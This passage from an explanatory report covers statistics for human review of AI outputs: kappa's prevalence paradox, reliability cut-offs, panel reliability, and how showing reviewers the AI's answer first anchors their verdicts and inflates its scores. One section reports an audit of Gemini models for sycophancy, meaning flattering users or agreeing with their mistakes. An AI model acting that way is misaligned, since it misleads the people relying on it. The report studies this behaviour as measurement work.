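3. Repeat both steps at least 1,000 times and sort the scores.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

For the two-reviewer table, the estimate of Cohen's kappa is 0.52, and its interval runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.70. Because the interval includes values below 0.4, a project that had promised a kappa above 0.4 could not claim to have shown it. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many findings.

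Drawing whole findings matters because votes on the same finding are related. Krippendorff's own version of the bootstrap instead draws pairs of votes and keeps expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues simulated it with 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Intervals from drawing whole items contained it close to 95% of the time, particularly with 200 items, but were less dependable with three raters than with five or ten. Some statistical software uses Krippendorff's version, so a program's method is worth checking. Zapf and colleagues also advise against the standard formula for a Fleiss' kappa interval because it produced intervals that were too narrow in most of their simulations.

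Resampling findings doesn't account for the possibility that other reviewers would have agreed more or less. For Krippendorff's example, Gwet calculates a 95% interval for alpha of 0.42 to 1 when only the items are treated as a sample, and 0.31 to 1 when the observers are too. The wider interval is the right one for estimating how well other workers from the same platform would agree. A simpler check is to recalculate the score with each reviewer left out in turn. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator was left out, so the result did not depend on any one person.

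## What an agreement score does and does not show

Two pairs of reviewers can agree equally often and get very different kappas. In the invented results below, each pair judges 100 findings and agrees on 90 of them.

| Pair 1 (illustrative) | B confirms | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A confirms | 45 | 5 |
| A rejects | 5 | 45 |

| Pair 2 (illustrative) | D confirms | D rejects |
|---|---|---|
| C confirms | 90 | 5 |
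| C rejects | 5 | 0 |

In pair 1, half the votes are confirmations, so random voting would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.80. In pair 2, 95% are confirmations. Two people voting at random at that rate would agree on 90.5% of findings, slightly more than this pair did, so kappa is −0.05. AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is lower when votes are one-sided, is 0.80 for pair 1 and 0.89 for pair 2.

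This is the prevalence problem. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) note in *Cross-replication Reliability* that it is also called the kappa paradox and that some critics want to abandon kappa altogether.

### Why reviews of mostly correct findings score low

A better AI system gives reviewers fewer false findings to reject. Suppose two reviewers vote independently and each is right 95% of the time, on true and false findings alike. They agree on 90.5% of findings whatever the AI's precision, but their kappa falls as precision rises.

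| Share of findings that are true (illustrative) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance that B also rejects a finding A rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 91% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 79% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 19% |

When 99% of findings are true, two reviewers as skilled as before each reject about six in every 100, and about five of those six rejections are mistakes. The reviewers usually make mistakes on different findings, so they seldom reject the same one.

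### Defect or fair warning?

Some researchers treat a low kappa as a flaw in the measure when the categories are unbalanced. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, mention a proposal to use AC1 in such cases, on the grounds that kappa can be misleadingly low even when agreement is genuine. Others see the low score as a warning that nobody can reproduce the rare answer.

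Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, take the first view. A language model labelled steps in AI agents' reasoning, such as "hypothesis" or "evidence", and the links between them. Three experts checked a sample of these labels and judged most of them correct. On average, pairs of experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067. The researchers attributed the low kappa to the one-sided answers and preferred PABAK, which was 0.853.

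Their detailed figures give more support to the second view. One expert rejected about 95 labels and another about five, and the published percentages imply that they rejected none of the same labels. The review is poor evidence about which labels were wrong. It is still evidence that most were acceptable, although the experts could see the model's answers, which can influence a judgment.

Kappa is exactly zero whenever one judge gives the same answer to every item, even if the two judges agree on almost all of them. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether a medical chatbot's answers suggested lab tests or a specialist, and nearly all the verdicts were "no". Two of the models agreed on 97.6% of answers but had a kappa of 0.000, which the researchers took as real disagreement about which answers deserved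 a "yes". Another pair agreed on 96.2% and had a kappa of 0.375, so one-sided answers don't always produce a kappa of zero. The first pair's score could still mean only that one model never answered "yes".

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) make both arguments in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They warn in the methods section that one-sided answers can deflate alpha, and in the discussion that such answers inflate raw agreement. In their study, six language models judged AI-written replies to requests for advice or decisions on matters such as finance and hiring. When one of the models judged the safety of the same replies in six languages, its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but alpha was 0.09.

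Some of the judges' low alpha scores depend on very few votes. The six judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, in both English and Arabic, yet alpha was 0.40 in English and 0.60 in Arabic. With about 300 replies in each language and 15 pairs of judges, only about ten pairs of votes per language were mismatched, which could come from just two replies with one dissenting judge each. On whether the English replies were safe, the judges agreed only 74% of the time and alpha was −0.04. That low score reflects a substantial dispute, because one judge called most of the replies unsafe while the others called most of them safe.

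Even a perfectly measured kappa would not show whether pair 2's rejections were correct. All 100 findings might be true, with each reviewer wrongly rejecting a different five, or ten might be false, with each reviewer correctly rejecting a different five of the ten. Each reviewer is right on 95 findings in either case, but all ten rejections are mistakes in the first case and correct in the second. No agreement score can distinguish the two cases, because the votes are identical.

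An expert could settle the matter by checking the ten disputed findings. A project should also report how often a second reviewer repeats a rejection (90% of the time for pair 1, never for pair 2). To find out whether reviewers can recognise false findings at all, it has to include more of them, because a sample with hardly any gives reviewers little chance to do so.

### Where the cut-offs come from

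Many projects interpret kappa with labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Scores below zero are "poor". Above zero, the labels change every 0.2, from "slight" through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example. They did not base the divisions on how often reviewers at each level were right.

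Krippendorff set stricter limits for alpha. He recommends relying on data that score at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits reflect a judgment about how much unreliability is acceptable, and he advises setting them according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. Suppose two reviewers agree completely on some findings and vote at random on the rest, at the same overall rates. Random votes on a fifth of the findings would give a score of 0.80, and random votes on a third would give 0.667.

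The two scales can lead to opposite decisions. A score of 0.62 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for a tentative conclusion on Krippendorff's. Wong and colleagues say that publications typically expect at least 0.6, while Liu and colleagues note that many texts argue for 0.80.

Neither scale adjusts for prevalence. As the AI improves, agreement among the reviewers who are right 95% of the time drops from "almost perfect" to "slight", even though their accuracy stays the same. The running example's kappa of 0.11 also counts as "slight", although the majority verdict is usually right.

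Fixed limits also suit some questions better than others. Wong and colleagues cite scores of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online discussions are toxic and 0.3 to 0.5 for comparing user preferences. People may reasonably differ on such questions, so a low score doesn't show that the reviewers were careless. Wong and colleagues argue that the rigid scale has led many dataset creators to stop reporting agreement.

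A very high score needs checking too. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, two annotators coded each paper. Fifteen free-text fields had a kappa of 1.00, but according to the survey, the text in these fields was entered by consensus, so the score does not measure how well people agree when they work separately. Kappa was 0.87 on the survey's main category, based on the codes assigned before a third person settled disagreements.

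### One reviewer or the whole panel

Kappa and alpha normally describe how well individual reviewers agree, but crowd projects usually publish a panel's combined answer. For averaged scores, the Spearman-Brown formula from the previous section, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), converts the reliability of a single reviewer, r, into the reliability of the average of k reviewers. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.30, the average of five reviewers has a reliability of about 0.68, and the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.81.

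Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated how similar the words in each pair were, and later researchers used only the average ratings. A single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, compared with 0.95 for the averages.

They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings for every pair. Alpha was 0.57 when they compared one rating per pair from each set and 0.94 when they compared the averages of all 13. The formula closely predicted this rise from only two ratings per pair, so a project can use a small pilot to decide how many reviewers to hire.

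The Spearman-Brown formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions. They suggest measuring the panel's reliability directly, by having a second panel review the same findings and calculating kappa between the two sets of verdicts. In the running example, the majority verdicts of two panels of five would match on about 73% of findings, giving a kappa of 0.35. Spearman-Brown gives 0.38, which is the reliability of the share of votes to confirm. The kappa for majority verdicts is lower because reducing that share to a yes or no discards some information.

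Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-reviewer score, which shows how consistently people apply the instructions, and the panel score, which shows how repeatable the published answers are. A panel score can be high even when the instructions are confusing, because enough votes will average out much of the confusion. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to panel scores.

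Averaging reviewers' scores does not remove an error they share, such as scoring the same kind of bug too harshly. The error can also inflate the single-reviewer reliability, and therefore the panel reliability that the formula calculates from it.

### Comparing two separate crowds

Members of a crowd may agree with each other but disagree with another crowd. Wong and colleagues developed cross-replication reliability to measure agreement between two crowds that judge the same items. Each comparison pairs a vote from one crowd with a vote from the other. The calculation corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, using each crowd's own overall rate of each answer.

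The method was tested on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. All three crowds judged the same videos using the same form.

| Emotion and cities | Agreement within the first city | Agreement within the second city | Agreement between cities | Normalised agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
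| Contentment: Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe: Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For sadness, people agreed with the other city almost as much as with people in their own. For contentment, people within each city agreed moderately or better, but there was no detectable agreement between the cities. Resampling votes from one city would not have revealed this, because every resample would come from the same population. The scores don't show why the cities differed or which was right. The two crowds may have understood "contentment" differently.

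To allow for disagreement within each crowd, the last column divides the score between cities by the square root of the product of the two internal scores. For awe, this is 0.08 divided by about 0.12, or 0.69 with unrounded inputs. Agreement between Mexico City and Budapest on awe is low mostly because people in both cities found it hard to judge consistently. Normalised agreement is close to the correlation the two crowds' average answers would have without random error.

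A project reviewing AI findings could make the same comparison between its crowd and a few experts. Wong and colleagues suggest giving a random subset of items to people the project trusts, with at least two votes on each item. If the crowd agrees internally much more than the experts do, the workers may be copying one another or following oversimplified instructions. If it agrees much less, the cause may be vague instructions, unequal skill or a more varied group. Two groups with similar internal scores might still agree on different answers, so high normalised agreement between them is better evidence that the crowd is making the same judgments as the experts.

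### A withdrawn kappa of 0.71

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. An AI judge scored 8,830 responses, and five people rated 73 of those responses to check its scores. In the first version of the paper, Keough reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 among three of the raters and took this as confirmation that sycophancy was a well-defined thing to measure.

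Keough has since withdrawn that figure because he could not reproduce it from the data. It seems to have come from an early draft that used only 18 responses and three raters, after he had excluded a fourth who agreed with nobody. Excluding a rater who disagrees with the others almost always raises an agreement score.

| What the people rated | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | Mean Cohen's kappa, nine of ten pairs | 0.58 |
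| Yes-or-no verdict | Mean Cohen's kappa, all ten pairs | 0.52 |
| Severity from 1 to 5 | Mean kappa, all ten pairs | 0.21 |

The first two rows differ because one rater in a pair gave the same answer for all 18 responses that both had rated. Keough treats that pair's kappa as undefined and reports the average both without it and with it counted as zero.

The raters agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. An unweighted kappa would exaggerate the difference, since it counts scores of 3 and 4 as complete disagreement. Keough also picked responses on which the AI judge's repeated votes varied, so people might agree more on ordinary ones. The raters were Keough and four people from his immediate circle, three of them relatives, and he presents their ratings only as a consistency check.

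The AI judge's agreement with the human raters shows the same contrast. On the yes-or-no verdict, its kappa with their combined answer was 0.78, but its severity scores for sycophancy correlated at only 0.23 with their average scores. A project that validated only the verdict would have missed the weak agreement on severity. Even the 0.78 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.00, because the raters had classed only nine responses as sycophantic. The judge flagged six of those nine and no others. One more miss would have lowered kappa to 0.69.

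### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

Reviewers who share a blind spot can agree closely and still be wrong. Marston and colleagues tested language models on sorting AI-written statements from imaginary refugees by the kind of help needed. They point out that people may describe discrimination indirectly, by recounting how someone refused them a service. If a refugee describes a clinic turning her away because of her ethnicity, every reviewer might notice the word "clinic" and choose "medical treatment", so they would agree perfectly but fail to record the discrimination.

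Reviewers can also agree because they all misinterpret the question in the same way. Keough's raters scored flattery and refusal of the user's request on separate scales, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71 after he reversed one scale. The AI judge's scores for the same responses had a correlation of 0.07. The human raters may have assumed that a model that refused a request wasn't flattering the user, although a model can do both. Some of their agreement about sycophancy could therefore have been agreement about refusal.

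Instructions can produce the same effect. Suppose a project tells its five reviewers to reject any finding they can't verify from the page in front of them. Of the 80 true findings in the running example, 30 can only be checked against an outside source. If the reviewers follow the instruction and make no other mistakes, they confirm 50 true findings and reject the other 30 along with all 20 false ones. Kappa and alpha are both 1, and a second crowd with the same instructions would match the first exactly. But only 70% of the verdicts are right, while the original five reviewers, with a kappa of 0.11, reach the right verdict on 84%.

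## What happens to reviews when the AI's answer is shown first

If every reviewer sees the AI's answer first, it can lead them to agree on a wrong verdict, as a shared instruction can. Researchers can measure this anchoring by having a separate group judge the same items without seeing the AI's answers.

### An experiment with 410 crowd workers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) describe an experiment of this kind with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. They registered their hypotheses in advance. In the main part, five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The workers chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" when relatives had influenced a speaker's health decision. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had already labelled the same excerpts, and each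 of its labels was in effect a finding that the excerpt expressed a particular theme.

The researchers compared four groups:

- The control group saw no suggestions.
- A second group saw GPT-4's labels in a list headed "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI".
- A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form.

The crowd's verdict included every label that at least three of the five workers chose. The researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds of four and five. The table gives the average share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also applied.

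| Workers who had to choose the label | Control group | Groups that saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Crowds in the control group reached GPT-4's answer on their own 40% of the time. Showing the answer roughly doubled that rate, and unanimous support rose even more steeply.

Taking a majority vote doesn't remove this influence, because all five workers saw the same suggestion, and it can even magnify the shift. Suppose each worker independently applies one of GPT-4's labels 45% of the time without seeing it and 70% of the time after seeing it. The chance that at least three of five apply it then rises from 41% to 84%, an increase of 43 percentage points, compared with 25 for each worker.

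Workers who saw suggestions took longer, although the researchers had expected suggestions to save time. The control group spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 66 seconds for workers who saw highlighted labels and about 78 for those who saw a list. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful and accurate the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time.

Workers who saw suggestions said they were more confident in their answers and understood the task better. Workers failed 11.6% of the test questions included to check basic understanding, with no significant difference between the groups. But these questions were easy (in a pilot, 13 or 14 of 15 people agreed on the answers), so the test could have missed a change in how well workers handled harder excerpts.

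### Grading an AI against labels it influenced

Suggestions can also distort measurements of the AI's accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 when scored against the control group's verdicts, and 0.79 when scored against verdicts from workers who had seen GPT-4's labels in a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations. A version of the experiment with Llama, Meta's language model, gave a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.79.

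GPT-4's F1 score rose on 19 of the 20 labels, but the gains varied widely. It went from 0.20 to 0.76 on excerpts about health education by community organisations, and stayed at 0.81 on discussion of life after the pandemic. The workers may have interpreted some labels differently from GPT-4 and then adopted its interpretation when they saw it.

The change would also have affected the study's conclusions about New Yorkers. One label marked speakers who had considered data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. The control group applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motivations. Workers who saw the plain list applied it to 19, tying it for second place. A health department using the assisted labels could conclude that evidence had mattered to many more people. The experiment doesn't show which count was more accurate, because it had no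 independent answer key.

Researchers had found the same kind of inflation before modern language models. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. The students making corrections did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

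This produced three reference standards. The table shows how often each parser matched each standard on both which word a given word depends on and the type of relation between the two.

| Starting point for the reference standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were practically equal when compared against the human analysis. Each one looked clearly better than the other when the reference standard had started as that parser's output. A test for several AIs would therefore favour the AI whose suggestions were used to build it.

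Each parser also scored higher on labels based on the other parser's output than on labels people wrote from scratch. The two parsers shared some tendencies that the students didn't, and many of these remained after correction. Language models may share tendencies too. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama matched GPT-4's labels (average F1 of 0.62) better than it matched the unassisted crowd's.

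### Experts can follow suggestions too

Seeing an AI's suggestions first can sway experts as well as crowd workers, who are often new to the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied four policy experts who were labelling interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert chose from 20 topics for every paragraph of two interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.439 without the suggestions and 0.715 with them.

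With suggestions, GPT-4's precision measured against the experts' labels rose from 44.0% to 71.4%, and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%. This raised F1 from about 0.50 to about 0.75, similar to the rise among the crowd workers.

The averages hide large differences between the experts.

| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, no suggestions | Kappa with GPT-4, suggestions shown | Words per minute, no suggestions | Words per minute, suggestions shown |
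|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

Choi and colleagues left the fourth expert out of their speed comparison because of interruptions. The average speed of the other three more than doubled. The researchers say faster work went with closer agreement with the model, but the third expert worked almost four times as fast with hardly any change in agreement.

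Every expert's agreement rose, which makes anchoring a likely explanation. But each expert labelled different interviews with and without help, and some interviews may have been easier for GPT-4. The researchers reduced this problem by having each interview labelled once with suggestions and once without. With only four experts and four interviews, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The significance test compared hundreds of individual paragraphs, which doesn't make up for having so few experts.

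At an earlier stage, the experts had drawn up the list of topics themselves. The pair who saw GPT-4's proposals mostly merged or deleted them, and ended up with 12 topics. The other pair produced 27, though they were also reading different interviews. All four then discussed the topics and agreed on a final list of 20. GPT-4 had completely missed five of these, including policing and surveillance, which the experts argued strongly for keeping. Seeing an AI's suggestions can therefore affect what people look for, as well as how they judge what they find.

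### Two studies that found little distortion

Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Five medical experts and four teaching experts marked reasoning steps, such as forming a hypothesis or evaluating evidence, in texts by university students. Five of the nine received suggestions from a language-processing model, and the other four never did. The researchers also had work that all nine had done before the suggestions began.

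In the phases with suggestions, the assisted experts agreed with the model more than the unassisted experts did, by about 0.1 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. The two groups had differed by no more than 0.03 beforehand. Schulz and colleagues accept that the larger gap indicates a bias but call it negligible. They point out that an assisted and an unassisted expert agreed with each other about as well as two unassisted experts did. The two groups also used the four types of label in nearly the same proportions.

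The comparison between experts is useful evidence that the suggestions did not create a large split. The label proportions are weaker evidence, because a group could move labels from the right passages to the wrong ones without using any label more often. Each group also had only two or three people, so one person's habits could affect the results a lot. In one phase, an unassisted medical expert labelled evidence so differently that agreement within that group became negative.

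In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into events and mark each event as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer worked on five videos with suggested divisions and five without. The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds and raised agreement between volunteers from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

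The researchers checked whether suggestions had distorted the labels by building a consensus for each video and measuring how closely each person matched it. The scores were 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. They argue that blindly accepting wrong suggestions would have lowered the first score.

That argument depends on the consensus being independent of the suggestions, but three of the six people who labelled each video had seen them. If those three all keep a wrong division and the other three each choose a different one, the wrong division becomes the most common answer, and the people who copied it match the consensus best. A consensus built only from people who had not seen suggestions would have been a better test.

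Another of their results has a similar weakness. Assisted annotators produced segments whose images were more like each other and less like those in other segments. But the program that measured this similarity belonged to the same family as the one that generated the suggestions. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence of standardisation rather than accuracy.

### Why the results differ

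| Study | People | Task | Difference when people saw suggestions | Check on the quality of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 crowd workers | Themes in conversations | Crowd applied 81–87% of GPT-4's labels, up from 40% | No independent answers |
| Choi and colleagues | 4 experts | Topics in interviews | Kappa with GPT-4 of 0.72, up from 0.44 | No independent answers |
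| Berzak and colleagues | 5 trained students | Sentence structure | Parsers scored 88–89% on their own corrected output, against 82% on human labels | Judges who didn't know the labels' source |
| Schulz and colleagues | 9 experts | Steps in diagnostic reasoning | Alpha with the model about 0.1 higher | Comparison with unassisted experts |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | 18 volunteers | Events in video | Agreement between people of 0.67, against 0.62 | Consensus that included assisted labels |

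Ambiguity alone can't explain the differences, because most of these tasks were ambiguous. Even the medical and teaching experts often disagreed before they saw any suggestions. Expertise alone can't explain them either, because policy experts moved strongly towards GPT-4, while medical and teaching experts moved only a little towards their model.

Practice may be part of the explanation. Each expert in Schulz and colleagues' study had already labelled 250 texts without help, and the researchers told them to accept a suggestion only if they would have chosen it anyway. The experts accepted about 55% of the suggestions. The crowd workers were seeing their 20 labels for the first time. People who have settled on their own interpretation may rely less on the AI's, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the amount of practice.

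The measures also differ too much for a direct ranking. The figures of 81–87% cover only labels that GPT-4 proposed, not those that workers added. Kappa and alpha also count labels that the AI left out, and they correct for chance. The video study reports how well people agreed with one another but not how much closer they came to the suggestions, so it can't directly measure anchoring.

### The form of the suggestion

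In the experiment with 410 workers, unanimous support for GPT-4's answers was highest, at 38%, when labels were pre-highlighted. This was also the quickest form of assistance. Disclosing the source with the heading "Suggested tags from AI" didn't lead workers to rely on the suggestions much less. They rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew the source, and they adopted most of GPT-4's labels in both cases.

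How much work it takes to disagree can also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for carbon dioxide emissions in tables from company reports. This task has right answers, so the researchers could count both the wrong suggestions people accepted and the right ones they changed. They randomly varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether people had to correct any error they flagged, and whether good work earned a bonus.

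People who had to supply a correction flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. A project that asks reviewers to explain a rejection but lets them confirm a finding with one click would create a similar imbalance. It could instead require a short reason for both answers or for neither.

Making approval harder may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgment. The students who corrected parser output had to delete a symbol beside each word to approve the parser's analysis of it, which was meant to stop them from overlooking mistakes. They still left enough of each parser's errors uncorrected to inflate its score.

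Beck and colleagues also surveyed participants about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Scepticism wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about these people may explain their results. Scepticism may also be less useful when the AI makes fewer mistakes, because a sceptic then has more chances to reject a correct answer.

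Every group in this experiment saw suggestions, so the results show what makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but not how they would have done without suggestions.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An AI can also help reviewers by gathering or condensing evidence without telling them what to conclude. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting evidence about 120 statements that PolitiFact had checked. Two groups of 100 workers saw a list of web pages with titles and short extracts. When workers clicked on a result, one group saw the full page and the other saw a summary by a small Llama model. Each statement received ratings from five workers in each group, on PolitiFact's six-level scale.

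| Result | Full web pages | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings that matched PolitiFact | 31% | 31% |
| Most common rating matched PolitiFact | 42% | 38% |
| Median rating matched PolitiFact | 40% | 38% |
| Total time for 600 ratings | 23.7 hours | 20.5 hours |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The workers who read summaries took about 13% less time, and their agreement with one another, as measured by alpha, was higher overall and at every truth level except "pants on fire".

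The summaries may have helped workers focus on the same relevant facts. But everyone who opened a given page saw facts selected by the same model, so if it left out an important qualification, they would all miss it. The researchers list such omissions as a risk, but they did not plant faulty summaries to see whether workers would notice.

The finding of equal accuracy also has limits. On average, individual ratings were 1.27 levels away from PolitiFact's with full pages and 1.30 with summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.17 levels worse with summaries to 0.11 levels better, so a small loss of accuracy is possible. About 85% of workers in both groups never opened anything beyond the first search result, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well summaries would serve reviewers who need to weigh several conflicting documents.

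Even so, evidence leaves reviewers more to decide than a verdict does. For the dataset finding from the first section, an AI could show reviewers the documentation page that gives the number of pairs, without telling them that the paper is wrong. Reviewers would still depend on the AI to pick the right page, but they could compare the numbers themselves.

### Learning or copying?

Suppose three of five reviewers would confirm a finding on their own and two would reject it. After seeing the AI's answer, all five confirm it. Raw agreement rises from 40% to 100%. The two who changed their minds may have noticed a fact they had missed, or they may have deferred to the AI. The votes are the same either way, so the agreement score can't show which happened. The next section calculates how much copying weakens the evidence from such votes.

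In the study of AI summaries, agreement rose without any detectable gain in accuracy. Beck and colleagues warn that much of the research reporting high-quality labels from AI-assisted work measured quality by agreement between annotators. They also cite earlier work in which people working alone made fairly random mistakes, while the mistakes of people correcting a program followed more of a pattern. Such patterns can raise agreement.

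Berzak and colleagues tested quality more directly. For each sentence, the student who had not worked on it compared the human-based and parser-based labels wherever they differed, without knowing the source of either. These judges preferred the human-based label in about 57–64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. Correcting a parser's output had therefore produced somewhat worse labels, at least in the judges' opinion. However, the judges had trained alongside the other students for months and may have favoured the group's shared conventions.

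The human advantage was greatest, at 74–85%, when a student had approved a label that only one parser proposed. When both parsers had proposed the label, the judges were nearly evenly divided. The researchers suggest having people review labels on which several parsers agree and write the rest from scratch. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a related system, in which a second model picks out doubtful AI labels for people to redo. Both approaches save time, but neither would have people redo a label that the models confidently agreed on but got wrong.

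Another possible test is to take the suggestions away. People who have learned something should do better afterwards, while people who were only copying should return to their old answers. In Schulz and colleagues' study, the medical experts stayed slightly closer to the model after the suggestions stopped, while the effect on the teaching experts faded. This doesn't show that the medical experts had improved, because people can also learn to repeat a model's mistakes.

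*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies speakers from what they say, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. Their first answers can then be used to measure agreement without the model's influence, and the model's answer can still reveal things they missed. In one case, annotators had overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. An expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly because the annotators and the model disagreed, so the review would be less likely to catch mistakes that both had made.

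The clearest way to measure the effect of showing the AI's verdict first is to give reviewers test questions with known answers and show the verdict to a random half of the reviewers. *Modernizing Ground Truth* cites research in which labels from a language model made people less accurate when the model was wrong, a loss that can be easy to miss if the model is usually right. Suppose that seeing the verdict raises reviewers' sensitivity from 70% to 85% but lowers their specificity from 70% to 55%. If 80% of findings are true, their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, even though they now accept 45% of the false findings instead of 30%. If sensitivity and specificity both rise, the AI has helped reviewers tell true findings from false ones.

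## Why agreement on an AI's finding can be weak evidence

When reviewers have seen the AI's answer, some of their votes may repeat it. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a standard way to model this influence: each voter adopts an opinion leader's vote with a fixed probability, and otherwise follows their own judgment. In crowd review, the AI can be the opinion leader. Suppose each of the five reviewers in the running example copies the AI's answer half the time, independently of the others.

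Suppose a reviewer copies the AI on half of the findings and judges the other half independently, with 70% accuracy. The AI presents every finding as true, so copying it always means confirming. The reviewer therefore confirms 85% of true findings (the half they copy, plus 70% of the other half) and 65% of false ones (the half they copy, plus 30% of the other half).

| Illustrative calculation | No copying | Each reviewer copies half the time |
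|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| True findings that a majority confirms | 84% | 97% |
| False findings that a majority confirms | 16% | 76% |
| Precision of the confirmed findings | 95% | 84% |
| Majority verdicts that are right | 84% | 83% |
| Increase in the odds of truth from five confirmations | 69 times | 3.8 times |

Each reviewer looks more accurate because the AI they copy is right 80% of the time. But the majority now confirms about 15 of the 20 false findings instead of three. A team that looked only at individual scores would think showing reviewers the AI's answer had helped.

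When some reviewers copy the AI's finding, a confirmation loses most of its value as evidence. Reviewers then confirm 85% of true findings and 65% of false ones, so each confirmation multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 1.31 instead of 2.33. Five confirmations raise the probability to 94% instead of 99.6%. A rejection still divides the odds by 2.33, because nobody rejects a finding by copying, so one rejection slightly outweighs three confirmations.

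Copying also changes the best quota. Requiring two confirmations now gives about 19 errors per 100 findings, up from 12 and hardly better than the 20 from accepting everything. Requiring three now gives the fewest errors, about 17.

Once reviewers copy more than about 29% of the time, each is more likely than not to confirm a false finding, so adding reviewers while keeping the majority rule makes false findings harder to catch. At the 50% rate, a majority of 21 reviewers would confirm 92% of the false findings. If the project knew about the copying and required confirmation from more than about 76% of reviewers, a large panel could still separate true findings from false ones, but this would fail if reviewers always copied. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that when many voters follow one source, their collective decision reproduces that source, and extra voters add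 little information.

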